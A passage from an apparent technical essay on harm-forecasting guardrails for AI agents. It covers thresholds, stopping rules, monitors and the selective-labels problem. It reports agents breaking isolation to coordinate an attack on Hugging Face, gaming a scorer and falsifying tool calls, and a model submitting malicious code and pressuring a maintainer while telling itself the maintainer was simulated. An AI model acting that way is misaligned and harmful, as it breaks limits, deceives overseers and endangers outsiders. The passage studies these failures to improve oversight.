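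They use the example to argue that a predictor which would let this happen is very unlikely to come out of training by chance. They take 100 safety-critical replies for each of 100 users, or 10,000 in all. Among predictors with about the same overall training error, they suppose that 1 per cent would wrongly pass any given reply. If the errors were independent, the fraction that would wrongly pass all 10,000 would be:

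0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

This is a fraction of possible predictors, not the probability that users come to harm. It addresses the worry that training might by chance produce a predictor whose errors all favour one harmful outcome. The authors call the 1 per cent illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. In practice, such errors would often share a cause. A predictor that fails to recognise that a user is becoming dependent on the chatbot may make the same mistake in all 10,000 replies. In the extreme case where one blind spot causes every error, the fraction is 1 per cent.

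The calculation also assumes that passing each harmful reply is a mistake, which may not be true when harm is gradual. Suppose a user starts with a 0.1 per cent risk of severe harm, and each reply adds 0.05 to the log-odds if the conversation stops there. With α = 1, an honest and perfectly accurate predictor passes every reply. After 100 replies, the log-odds have risen by 5 and the risk is about 13 per cent.

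It could help to forecast earlier signs of harm, such as whether, a month from now, the user will be sleeping less, seeing fewer friends or spending more hours with the chatbot. These changes are easier to measure than a breakdown a year later, but a forecast for each reply would still find only a tiny effect, so the guardrail would have to compare a whole month of conversation with a month without it. If developers trained the chatbot to reduce these signs, it could learn to encourage users to say that they were sleeping well and seeing friends, whether or not they were.

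## Harm that happens through other people and other AI agents

An email, a piece of advice or a software update does no damage until a reader, customer or maintainer acts on it. To forecast such harm, a predictor has to model both what an action does to a machine and how people and other agents will respond to it.

### Forecasting the response

Let r stand for a possible response to the action a. The risk is a sum over all the responses:

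P(H | do(a)) = sum over responses r of P(r | do(a)) × P(H | r, do(a))

The responses must not overlap, and together they must cover every possibility, including no response at all.

Suppose the agent on the server can't delete the access logs itself, so it proposes an email advising the administrator to delete them. As before, the one-week risk that someone needs a missing record is 6 per cent if the logs are deleted and 0.5 per cent if they are kept. The chances of each response from the administrator are invented.

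| Administrator's response | Chance after the email | Risk that follows | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the logs | 60% | 6% | 3.6% |
| Copies them, then deletes the originals | 25% | 0.5% | 0.125% |
| Does nothing | 15% | 0.5% | 0.075% |

The total risk is 3.8 per cent. If the administrator would otherwise leave the logs alone, the email raises the log-odds of harm by about 2.1, and a guardrail with α = 1 blocks it. Suppose the agent adds a sentence saying that auditors sometimes ask for these logs. If this cuts the chance of plain deletion to 10 per cent, the risk falls to 1.05 per cent, the log-odds rise by only 0.7, and the guardrail allows the email. The extra sentence lowers the risk only by changing what the administrator is likely to do.

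The abstention baseline has to be calculated separately. If there was already a 10 per cent chance that the administrator would delete the logs unprompted, the baseline is also 1.05 per cent and the revised email adds no risk.

Whether a message should be vetoed can depend on who reads it, because a new employee may follow advice that an experienced one would ignore. A tool call rarely includes information about the reader. Public messages are harder still to judge, since even a very unusual response becomes likely with enough readers. If one reader in 10,000 would misuse a post and 10,000 people read it, the chance that at least one misuses it is about 63 per cent.

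### Whose choices count

The sum includes harm no matter who completes it, but in law it often matters whether another person chose to cause the harm. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a free, deliberate and informed act by someone who intends the harm usually breaks the causal chain. If a man lends his neighbour a ladder and the neighbour uses it for a burglary, the neighbour caused the burglary and the lender only provided an opportunity. The chain doesn't break if the other person acted under threat or without knowing the relevant facts. An administrator who deletes the logs because the email didn't mention audits has not made an informed choice, so the agent's part still counts as a cause.

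The alternative is to count any harm the act makes more likely, even if another person or AI agent acts in between. The 2026 rule from Bengio and colleagues does this. In their example, a single actor accumulates resources, and that actor may be a third party. Their safety argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, but the rule makes no exception for it.

| Proposed action | If free choices break the chain | If any rise in probability counts |
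|---|---|---|
| Send the administrator the email that doesn't mention audits | Block | Block |
| Tell a man who has threatened his former partner where she lives | Allow, unless a separate duty forbids it | Block |
| Explain which household cleaners produce poisonous gas when mixed | Allow | Depends on how much the answer raises the risk |

The address case is a serious problem for the free-choice view. Hart and Honoré accepted that someone can be responsible for providing an opportunity if they had a duty to guard against the harm, so a guardrail built on their view would need a list of such duties. Their theory is mainly about who is responsible for past harm, whereas a guardrail is meant to prevent harm, and the man's free choice doesn't make the attack less predictable.

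A guardrail that counts every rise in probability can block ordinary information. Suppose that, of every million people who ask about cleaning products, one would deliberately poison someone if refused an answer, and three would if given it. The log-odds rise by 1.1, so the guardrail withholds a safety warning that nearly everyone would use properly. A broader definition of H could change the decision. If H includes accidents, and the answer cuts accidental poisonings from 20 to 5 in a million, the total falls from 21 to 8 and the guardrail allows the answer.

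Comparing the expected harm from answering with the expected harm from abstaining also helps when the information is easy to find, because most would-be poisoners would find it anyway. But this reasoning can fail when many systems rely on it. Suppose ten assistants can each explain something rare and dangerous. If each one's guardrail predicts that the other nine will explain it, every guardrail calculates that its own assistant's answer adds almost no risk.

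People are entitled to some information even when it raises the risk of harm. For example, a patient who reads an accurate list of side effects may decline a medicine and become more ill as a result. The probability rule could block that list. It would also allow an email falsely telling the administrator that deleting logs is a crime, because the lie makes H less likely. An agent that keeps rewriting a blocked message until it passes could easily arrive at such a lie, so a guardrail for messages needs a separate check for honesty.

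Designers can compromise by splitting the sum into two parts, each with its own threshold. The first would cover responses by people whom the agent misled or pressured, or who lacked an important fact. The second would cover free and informed choices to do harm, with a higher but finite threshold. Responses by other AI agents fit better in the first group, with its lower threshold, at least by default. Hart and Honoré were writing about human choices, and an agent that follows a planted instruction has hardly made an informed choice.

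### Simulating how advice spreads

Advice can also affect people who never read it. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2025) tests whether a language model can predict such effects well enough to improve a chatbot's answers. Given a prompt and a draft answer, the model lists events that could follow, then events that could follow those, and so on. It rates each event's likelihood and severity as low, medium or high, and its timing as days, months or years. It picks the most likely and serious events, identifies the groups they would affect, such as small business owners, and describes each group's probable concerns. The chatbot uses all this to revise its answer.

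The team wrote a test of 100 prompts that look harmless but could lead to harm if someone acted on the answer. The simulation improved recognition of these indirect harms by over 20 per cent. On three existing safety tests, GPT-4o judged the revised answers against those from a method in which models debate each other. The revised answers won in 92, 76 and 54 per cent of cases. The simulation method did worst on the test with long, misleading stories that hide a harmful request.

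These results are better evidence that the method makes answers safer than that it forecasts accurately. The existing tests consist largely of harmful requests, which a chatbot can refuse without foreseeing any chain of events. For the new prompts, a language model wrote possible long-term consequences, and human annotators checked whether they made sense. A method that produces plausible chains of events is likely to do well on such a test whether or not the events would happen.

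Only one example used a real outcome. Without giving names or the year, Sun and colleagues described the plan behind the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars detected official tests and reduced their emissions during them. The model's first answer helped with the plan, but the simulation predicted an investigation and public outcry, and the revised answer advised against the plan. However, the model had almost certainly read about the scandal in training, and removing the names would not erase what it had learned.

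Of the errors Sun and colleagues found in the simulated chains, 71.6 per cent were causal inconsistencies. They also acknowledge that the method doesn't model uncertainty in a chain of events. This matters for a guardrail because five events in a row, each with a 50 per cent chance, have only a 3 per cent chance of all happening. In its present form, the simulation is more useful for finding responses that designers might overlook than for estimating how likely those responses are.

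### When the forecast changes the outcome

People may also respond to the forecast itself. Suppose a predictor publishes the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in a popular program this week, and a higher figure persuades more users to install the fix. If the true chance is 60 per cent minus half the published figure, a forecast of 60 per cent will be wrong, because users who believe it will bring the true chance down to 30 per cent. A forecast of 40 per cent will be accurate, because the true chance will then also be 40 per cent.

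Bengio and colleagues make this agreement a condition on any published value q:

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

Q is the predictor's estimate, y is the statement it forecasts, and x is the context. A value that meets the condition is called a fixed point, because the predictor would give the same answer after accounting for the effect of publishing it.

Some questions have several fixed points, meaning predictions that are accurate once published. Suppose depositors leave their money in a bank if the published chance of collapse is below 50 per cent, which keeps the true chance at 10 per cent. If the published chance is 50 per cent or above, they withdraw their money and the true chance becomes 90 per cent. Both 10 and 90 per cent are accurate if published, so whoever picks the figure largely determines whether the bank collapses.

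In Bengio and colleagues' design, the software around the predictor chooses among the fixed points by explicit, audited criteria, such as a lower chance of H. The predictor, which is meant not to favor any outcome, doesn't make this choice.

There may also be no fixed point. Suppose users ignore any warning below 50 per cent, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of attack, but all install the fix at 50 per cent or above, which cuts the chance to 5 per cent. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the software could then publish the value closest to the chance of attack that results from publishing it. Here that value is just under 50 per cent, about 30 points too low. Publishing exactly 50 per cent would be less accurate, at 45 points too high, but would reduce the chance of attack to 5 per cent. The criteria therefore have to specify whether accuracy or safety comes first.

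A guardrail's verdict can change people's behaviour even if nobody sees its risk estimate. Suppose a deletion carries a 2 per cent risk of harm if the administrator checks it carefully and 6 per cent if she doesn't. If she stops checking once she knows the guardrail has approved the deletion, the guardrail should use 6 per cent as the risk of allowing it.

### What single records showed in the Hugging Face attack

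In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR with a researcher from Redwood Research, OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board. They sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and the main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation's automated scorer worked.

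Judging each agent separately could probably have stopped much of this. METR found that agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, though this rarely stopped them. Breaking into another company's servers is harmful regardless of what anyone else does, so a guard on each tool call could have detected the danger without information about the other agents.

The joint plan was much harder to see in one agent's record. METR used AI models to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned information about the scorer or access to it, but only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour. One coordinating agent sent hundreds of assignments, and some recipients passed on parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that came from this coordinator. METR reconstructed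 what happened by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. It warns that the AI models it used were often unreliable and that it did not check the 100 classifications in detail.

Some messages were dangerous mainly because of how their readers would respond. After agents shared an important discovery on the board, hundreds of others switched to the attack. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active there soon took part. A forecast that covered only the sender's own next actions would have missed most of this risk.

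A guard that monitored the whole group could have raised an alarm roughly two days before the attack. On 8 July, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages within three hours of the first one. These agents should have had no contact, so that many messages would have been a warning sign even to a guard that couldn't interpret them.

Forecasting the attack would have required a model of how the agents behave together. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio suggested anticipating what capable agents will do by asking what a rational goal-seeker would do, and argued that agents with overlapping goals have a reason to collaborate. This fits much of what happened, but METR also found agents that shared discoveries with no clear benefit to their own tasks, and some that volunteered for experiments that risked making them fail. One OpenAI researcher noted that the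 agents' training had included collaboration in certain cases, which may explain this. A predictor that assumed each agent pursued only its own score would have underestimated how much they helped each other.

### Judging a group as one unit

Judging each action separately isn't safe, even with a perfect forecast of what the other agents will do. Suppose two agents might leak a confidential file. In a two-part leak, one copies the file to a shared folder and the other makes the folder public, so the leak needs both actions. In a duplicate leak, each sends the file to the same outsider, so either action alone is enough. The chance of harm is 0.1 per cent without a leak and 90 per cent with one.

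| What the guardrail compares | Two-part leak | Duplicate leak |
|---|---|---|
| One action with none, if the other agent does not act | 0.1% → 0.1%: allow | 0.1% → 90%: block |
| One action with none, if the other agent acts | 0.1% → 90%: block | 90% → 90%: allow |
| Both actions with neither | 0.1% → 90%: block | 0.1% → 90%: block |

Only the comparison for the whole group catches both leaks. The 2026 rule for single releases holds the guardrail's treatment of all other queries fixed. In a duplicate leak, blocking one agent helps only if the other is blocked too, so under this rule the guardrail may block both or allow both. Much the same could happen with 700 attackers, since removing any one of them would probably make little difference to whether the attack succeeds. The separate limit on the whole deployment avoids this by comparing everything the system does with always abstaining.

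A guardrail cannot test every possible group of agents, because 1,200 agents can form more than 10^361 groups. It needs data on which agents share messages, files or tasks, so that it can concentrate on the groups that could act together.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), lists much of the necessary information. It recommends a log of every agent's actions, messages and relevant context, a graph of how information flows between agents, and a lasting identity for each running copy of an agent, because two copies of one model can do different things. The logs must be kept where the agents cannot access them, since METR found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts from the Hugging Face incident contained tool calls that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests.

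In a 2025 event-planning experiment described by Reid and colleagues, OpenAI's model o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested that it contained the list. Other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed, and four agents spent four days searching for it, even though people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Creating an empty file is nearly harmless in itself, so to foresee the wasted work, a predictor would have had to forecast how other agents would interpret the file's name. With a label showing who created the file, and on what evidence, the agents could have seen that it was not a real export.

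Reid and colleagues point out that agents that each pass a safety test can still form an unsafe system. They recommend testing the agents together in a sandbox, starting with a few and running many rounds, because failures between agents often take time to develop. These tests could also give a harm predictor examples of group behaviour to learn from.

A company can collect this information for its own agents, but it has no such control over the other companies' agents they work with. Companies that share a platform could agree to exchange logs. On the open internet, no one has authority over all the agents, so a guardrail has to treat most of them as unknown. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether their safety argument holds when several of their predictors interact, as could happen if each company ran its own.

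### Finding the responsible step afterwards

Training a predictor on failures in groups of agents requires labels for the steps that went wrong. Recent methods use different rules to find those steps.

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) attributes a failed task to the earliest error whose correction would have made the task succeed. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead attributes the failure to a later checker if that checker was supposed to catch the mistake. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a verifier misses it two steps later. A guard trained on the earliest-error rule would learn to raise the alarm when the fact is invented, while a guard trained on the missed-check rule would learn to treat the situation as recoverable until the verifier fails.

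Other methods can assign blame to several agents. *ASCon* (2026) gives each faulty agent its own list of faulty steps and types of failure. *VerifyMAS* (2026) does not blame agents that only followed a faulty agent's instructions, unless their own actions contributed. In the contact-list case, Sonnet would probably share the blame because it created the file.

If a step counts as decisive when correcting it would have prevented the failure, several steps can qualify. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points this out. It is also possible that none qualify. If two agents each leak the same file, correcting only one of them doesn't prevent the leak, so neither agent's step counts as decisive even though both leaked the file.

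Human judgments aren't a reliable standard either. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) notes that human annotators often disagree about which step caused a failure, and uses a language model as the judge instead. The model may apply one rule more consistently than people do, but its answers are hard to check when people disagree about which answers are right.

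## When to block, and what blocking early leaves unknown

The methods for finding the step responsible for a failure need runs that failed. A guardrail that blocks early may prevent a failure, but nobody then learns whether the run would have failed. Choosing when to block is what mathematicians call a stopping problem. After each step, the guardrail can stop the agent or let it continue, and each further step may bring more evidence, more harm or both.

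### Comparing the costs of two mistakes

Let p be the probability that an action leads to harm, L the cost of that harm, and B the cost of a false alarm, such as an unfinished task. Suppose that blocking always prevents the harm and that the guardrail has only one chance to decide. Then:

expected cost of allowing = p × L

expected cost of blocking = (1 − p) × B

Blocking is cheaper when the first cost is higher than the second, which rearranges to:

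p > B / (B + L)

If the designers assign a loss of 1,000 to the harm and 10 to a false alarm, the guardrail should block when the probability of harm, p, exceeds 10/1,010, or just under 1 per cent. If they assign a loss of a million to the harm, the threshold falls to 0.001 per cent. Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so the designers don't have to express either in money.

When the harm could happen anyway, only the part of the risk that blocking would remove should count. This leads to different decisions from the log-odds rule that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2026. Suppose an action raises the risk of harm from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent. The log-odds rise by 2.3, so a guardrail with α = 1 blocks the action. But if the harm is a loss of 1,000 and a false alarm is a loss of 10, blocking prevents an expected loss of only 0.9, so a rule that compares the losses allows the action. Both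 rules would block it if the harm were a loss of more than about 11,000. A designer who uses the log-odds rule therefore needs to set α for each harm event according to its severity.

### The value of waiting

A guardrail that can check again later doesn't have to decide at once. Suppose 2 per cent of episodes are harmful and the costs are the same as before. Blocking every episode now costs an average of 9.8 per episode (0.98 × 10), and never blocking costs 20 (0.02 × 1,000). If these were the only two options, the guardrail should block.

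Now suppose that one step later a check will catch 90 per cent of harmful episodes and wrongly flag 5 per cent of harmless ones. A share w of the harmful episodes do their damage before the check runs. The average cost of waiting is:

0.02 × 1,000 × (w + 0.1 × (1 − w)) + 0.98 × 0.05 × 10

| Choice | Average cost per episode |
|---|---|
| Never block | 20.00 |
| Block now | 9.80 |
| Wait, if a tenth of harmful episodes do their damage meanwhile | 4.29 |
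| Wait, if half do | 11.49 |

Waiting leads to a smaller loss than blocking as long as w is below about 41 per cent. In the server example, w is close to zero if the delete command only moves the logs to a recycling folder. If the command erases them at once, w is 1 and waiting leads to a loss of 20.49. This is worse than never blocking, because the check raises false alarms and prevents nothing.

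Evidence is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. A poor check might catch 60 per cent of harmful episodes and wrongly flag half of the harmless ones. Even if no damage occurred during the wait, an episode that passed this check would still have a 1.6 per cent chance of being harmful. That is above the 1 per cent threshold, so the guardrail would block whatever the result.

If the guardrail can wait for a good check, the risk has to be higher before it should block immediately. With the 90 per cent check still to come and w at a tenth, it should block at once only if p is above 4.8 per cent. If w is a half, the threshold is 1.7 per cent. With w at a tenth and p below about 0.06 per cent, the guardrail can allow the episode without checking, because even an alarm would leave the risk under 1 per cent.

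When many checks remain, designers can work backwards from the last one. Let V(p) be the average cost of the best choices from now on, h the chance that a harmful episode does its damage in the next step, and p′ the updated risk after that step if no damage has occurred:

V(p) = the lower of (1 − p) × B and p × h × L + (1 − p × h) × average of V(p′)

The hardest number to obtain is h, because estimating it requires records of how quickly damage occurs in harmful episodes, and developers have few such records for rare harms. That speed can also change when a new model replaces the old one.

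### Wald's test and monitors for agents

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a method for similar decisions during the Second World War, when inspectors wanted to accept or reject batches of supplies after as few tests as possible. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, keeps a running ratio:

ratio = probability of the evidence so far if the batch is bad / probability of the same evidence if it is good

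The inspector rejects the batch when the ratio reaches an upper limit, accepts it when the ratio falls to a lower limit, and otherwise tests another item. For a false alarm rate of 1 per cent and a miss rate of 10 per cent, the limits are roughly 90 (0.9/0.01) and 0.1 (0.1/0.99). Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, for independent observations, no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

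The E-valuator monitor uses the same ratio to compare how likely a checker's scores are in unsuccessful and successful runs. It has an upper threshold for the ratio but no lower one, so monitoring never ends early because a run looks safe. That makes sense for an agent, which can do harm after a long stretch of good behaviour.

A limit set only by the false-alarm rate can make a guardrail block far too late. If 2 per cent of runs are harmful, the risk is already about 65 per cent when the ratio reaches 90. With one check left, the cost calculation would block at a risk of 4.8 per cent, which corresponds to a ratio of about 2.5. At that limit, the guarantee allows up to 40 per cent of harmless runs to set off the alarm. That may be acceptable when a missed harm is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, but few people would want to use an agent that could be stopped that often.

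Wald's test also assumes that a batch is good or bad from the start. An agent might work properly for 200 steps and then follow a planted instruction. If each good step multiplies the ratio by 0.98, the ratio falls to about 0.02 over those 200 steps. If each bad step then triples it, it takes eight bad steps to reach 90, instead of the five it would take from a starting value of 1.

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy, which here means never letting the ratio fall below 1. The alarm then always comes within five bad steps. But reassuring evidence can no longer build up, so a harmless run that lasts long enough will eventually set off the alarm. Designers therefore have to choose between reacting quickly to a change and limiting false alarms in runs of any length.

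### Responses between allowing and blocking

Holding an action, as DreamGuard sometimes does, stops it from doing damage while the guardrail gathers evidence. With w at zero, the 90 per cent check costs 2.49 per episode, plus the cost of the delay. If a tenth of harmful episodes would otherwise do damage during the wait, a hold is worthwhile as long as the delay costs less than 1.80. A hold only helps if the guardrail or a person uses the time to investigate. For example, holding the log deletion until Tuesday won't reveal Thursday's audit unless one of them checks whether anyone needs the logs.

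Asking a person to review flagged episodes helps little in this example. The check flags 6.7 per cent of episodes, and about a quarter of those are harmful. If a reviewer costs 5 per case and never makes a mistake, asking about every flagged episode lowers the average cost only from 2.49 to 2.34, because a false alarm costs only 10. A reviewer who rejected only 13.6 per cent of the harmful cases, as Anthropic's paid testers did with dangerous commands, would raise the average cost to about 17.9. The testers met one such command among many routine requests, so a reviewer who saw only flagged cases would probably do better. But the reviewer would have to reject over 99 per cent of the harmful cases to lower the average cost. If a false alarm cost 100, about 75 per cent would be enough.

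Running the action in a sandbox beforehand shows its immediate effects but not what happens later or how people respond. A successful sandbox run of the log deletion would show forty gigabytes of free space and no errors.

These responses take time or money, so a guardrail should save the slow or expensive ones for unclear cases. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) describes a system that does this for tool calls. A rule engine gives each call a risk score between 0 and 1, based on the tool, its arguments and the files it would affect. A command to drop a database, for example, scores 0.95. The system runs calls below a lower threshold, blocks those at or above an upper one, and sends the rest to a separate language model, which reads the call and the agent's recent reasoning and classifies each one as safe, unsafe or uncertain.

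If the answer is uncertain, a slower check assesses whether the call more likely came from the user's wishes or from a planted instruction. If it finds an attack, SafeHarness blocks the call, restores an earlier saved state and limits the agent to less powerful tools. The agent can regain its tools after a period without problems. On average, SafeHarness cut unsafe behaviour by about 38 per cent and successful attacks by about 42 per cent compared with no protection.

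The slowest check examines what caused a call, not its consequences. If a user sincerely asks the agent to delete the access logs, the check would attribute the call to a legitimate request, even though the deletion could do harm. The rule engine's score isn't a probability, so a designer can't calculate its thresholds from how bad the harm and false alarms would be. Restoring a saved state can bring back a deleted file, but it can't undo sending an email.

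### Why false alarms go unmeasured

To set any of these thresholds, designers need to know how often the predictor is wrong. They can learn only part of this from ordinary use, because they never see whether a blocked action would have done harm.

Suppose a guardrail checks 100,000 calls and blocks 400, and 30 of the calls it allows lead to harm. The table shows two possibilities.

| If the 400 blocked calls had run | Share of all harmful calls that the guardrail blocked | False alarms |
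|---|---|---|
| All 400 would have done harm | 93% | 0 |
| 10 would have done harm | 25% | 390 |

The company's records would be identical in both cases. If its developers then train a new predictor and label every blocked call as harmful, the new model learns to repeat the old one's mistakes. If they leave the blocked calls out, the new model has no examples of the calls that the old one rated most dangerous.

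Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) call this *The Selective Labels Problem*. In their main example, bail, a court finds out whether a defendant commits a crime before trial only if the judge releases the defendant. An algorithm's developers can't safely guess the missing outcomes from similar defendants who were released, because the judge may have noticed something in court that isn't in the records.

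Their solution uses the fact that some judges release more people than others. It starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judge, because their outcomes are all known. The algorithm then selects the riskiest of them to detain, until its overall release rate matches a stricter judge's. If cases reach the judges at random, comparing the crime rates shows whether the algorithm chooses better than the stricter judge.

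A company could do the same by sending its traffic at random to a lenient guardrail, which blocks 1 per cent of calls, and a strict one, which blocks 3 per cent. To test a new predictor, it would take the calls that the lenient guardrail allowed and remove those the predictor rated riskiest, until the total blocked reached 3 per cent. It could then compare the harm from the remaining calls with the harm from those the strict guardrail allowed. But it would learn nothing about the 1 per cent that the lenient guardrail blocked, which probably had the most at stake.

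A guardrail's designers can store everything it read before each decision, so hidden information isn't the problem it is with a judge. But they still have no outcomes for the calls it blocks. If it blocks every call with a score above 10 per cent, even complete records can't show what those calls would have done.

Allowed calls don't always get correct labels either, since harm can go unnoticed for months. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, from January 2026, which Anthropic found only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2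 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

### Tasting the apples that look bad

Missing outcomes also affect how a guardrail learns over time. *Apple Tasting* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 2000) studies this problem using a learner that sorts apples into good and bad by their appearance. The learner finds out whether it was right only about the apples it accepts and tastes, so it never discovers when it has rejected a good one.

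A guardrail that learns from outcomes can correct its misses when the harm comes to light, but it can't correct its false alarms, because it never observes what a blocked call would have done. It becomes stricter after misses without any evidence from blocked calls that it should be more lenient, so it tends to become too cautious.

One remedy is to let a small random share of blocked actions run. Suppose a guardrail will block 10,000 calls, and four of its rules each block a type of call that is really harmless. If it releases a share r of the blocked calls, each mistaken rule blocks about 1/r harmless calls before a release exposes it. In the worst case, all the other calls it releases do harm. The total cost is then at most about:

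10,000 × r × L + 4 × B / r

If both mistakes are equally bad, the best value of r is 2 per cent. With L at 1,000 and B at 10, the best value falls to 0.2 per cent. At that rate, the guardrail would release 20 of the 10,000 calls, and each mistaken rule would block about 500 harmless calls before anyone noticed.

Random releases also give a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. If a company releases 20 of its 400 blocked calls and one does harm, the best estimate is that 20 of the 400 would have done harm and the other 380 were false alarms. But the sample is so small that the number of harmful calls could plausibly be anywhere from almost none to 100. Releasing more calls would improve the estimate but cause more harm.

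No company could justify randomly releasing a blocked call that might expose customers' passwords. A company could release only calls that it can undo, but the results would then describe only those calls. People can instead review a sample of blocked calls without running them. This is safe, but it yields only the reviewers' opinions about what would have happened, and the reviewers may share the predictor's mistakes.

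Before enforcing a new guardrail's verdicts, developers can record them for a while and let every action run. This shows them the outcome of each action, including those the guardrail would have blocked. Because the guardrail prevents no harm during this period, the approach suits situations where another working safeguard is already in place or the agent can't reach anything valuable.

### The UK test that ran on the live internet

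A test in July 2026 shows what can happen when nothing stops an agent that has internet access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well seven models could solve cybersecurity challenges. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). To measure the models' full abilities, AISI had connected the agents to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

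According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and tried to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But AISI noted that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented harm, and by a narrow margin.

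The activity took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and learned of the problem when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. AISI then stopped all the runs within an hour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the most serious run continued until the model reached its token limit. In terms of the stopping problem, AISI accepted the risk of waiting without a check that would make the wait useful.

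The risk was also higher than AISI had assumed. AISI had judged internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to the agent unless it broke the rules. The error probably made misbehaviour more likely, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

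AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has since tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and changed the design of its tests. The institute resumed most of the work around the start of October.

### What an earlier stop would have hidden

If a guardrail had blocked the first malicious submission, the record would have ended with one blocked call. Nobody would have learned that the agent would persist after an outsider challenged its code, or that it would try to make its earlier activity look harmless. Nor would anyone have known whether the project's own reviewers would catch the problem. AISI also would not have seen later agents find and reuse material another agent had left behind.

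None of this justifies running the experiment on people who hadn't agreed to it. The question is how much investigators could have learned safely from a record that ended at the block. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) looks at why Mythos 5 went beyond its task. The full technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), relies largely on replays that start just before the malicious submission.

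Agents on long tasks periodically replace their record of the run with a shorter summary. Järviniemi and colleagues summarized the run up to that point and added to the summary up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the agent continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access invented the result of every tool call, so the agent's actions had no real effect. In separate trials, they stopped at the same point and asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

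After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Yet it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Five of the six other models in the comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The sixth, Opus 5.5, did not attack.

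Holding an action and asking the agent whether it is harmful would therefore be of little use as a guardrail, since these models answered correctly and attacked anyway. Reading the agent's reasoning is also unreliable. Depending on the model, 11 to 57 per cent of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. Mythos 5 often argued, on poor evidence, that the maintainer was part of the simulation. Anthropic found in one of its incidents that such reasoning would probably have kept its monitor from raising an alarm.

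### Early blocks can make different models look alike

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how far each went towards attacking an outsider. All of them often investigated an outside target, which affects no one, but they differed greatly in how often they attempted to deliver malicious code.

| Developer | Model | Runs in which it attempted delivery |
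|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

A guardrail that stopped every agent at the investigation stage would have prevented all these attempts. It would also have stopped many runs that would never have led to one, and its records might have looked much the same for Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5. Finding the difference requires letting the runs continue where they can't do harm. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) likewise describes testing that model with its cyber filters off, because they would have blocked the activity AISI wanted to measure.

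Even a completed run doesn't show what a model would do if the attack were easier. When GPT-5.5 didn't proceed, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or outside its task. A score of zero is therefore more reassuring for Opus 5.5, if its stated reasons are the real ones.

### How far to trust a replay

A replay is useful only if the agent behaves as it would have in the real run. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of the simulated scenarios that its tool results were fabricated, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main replay results. The newer Anthropic models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they suspected much more often that the scenario was a test of their alignment (whether they act as people intend). Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. AISI therefore can't tell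 how much of the improvement is real. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed.

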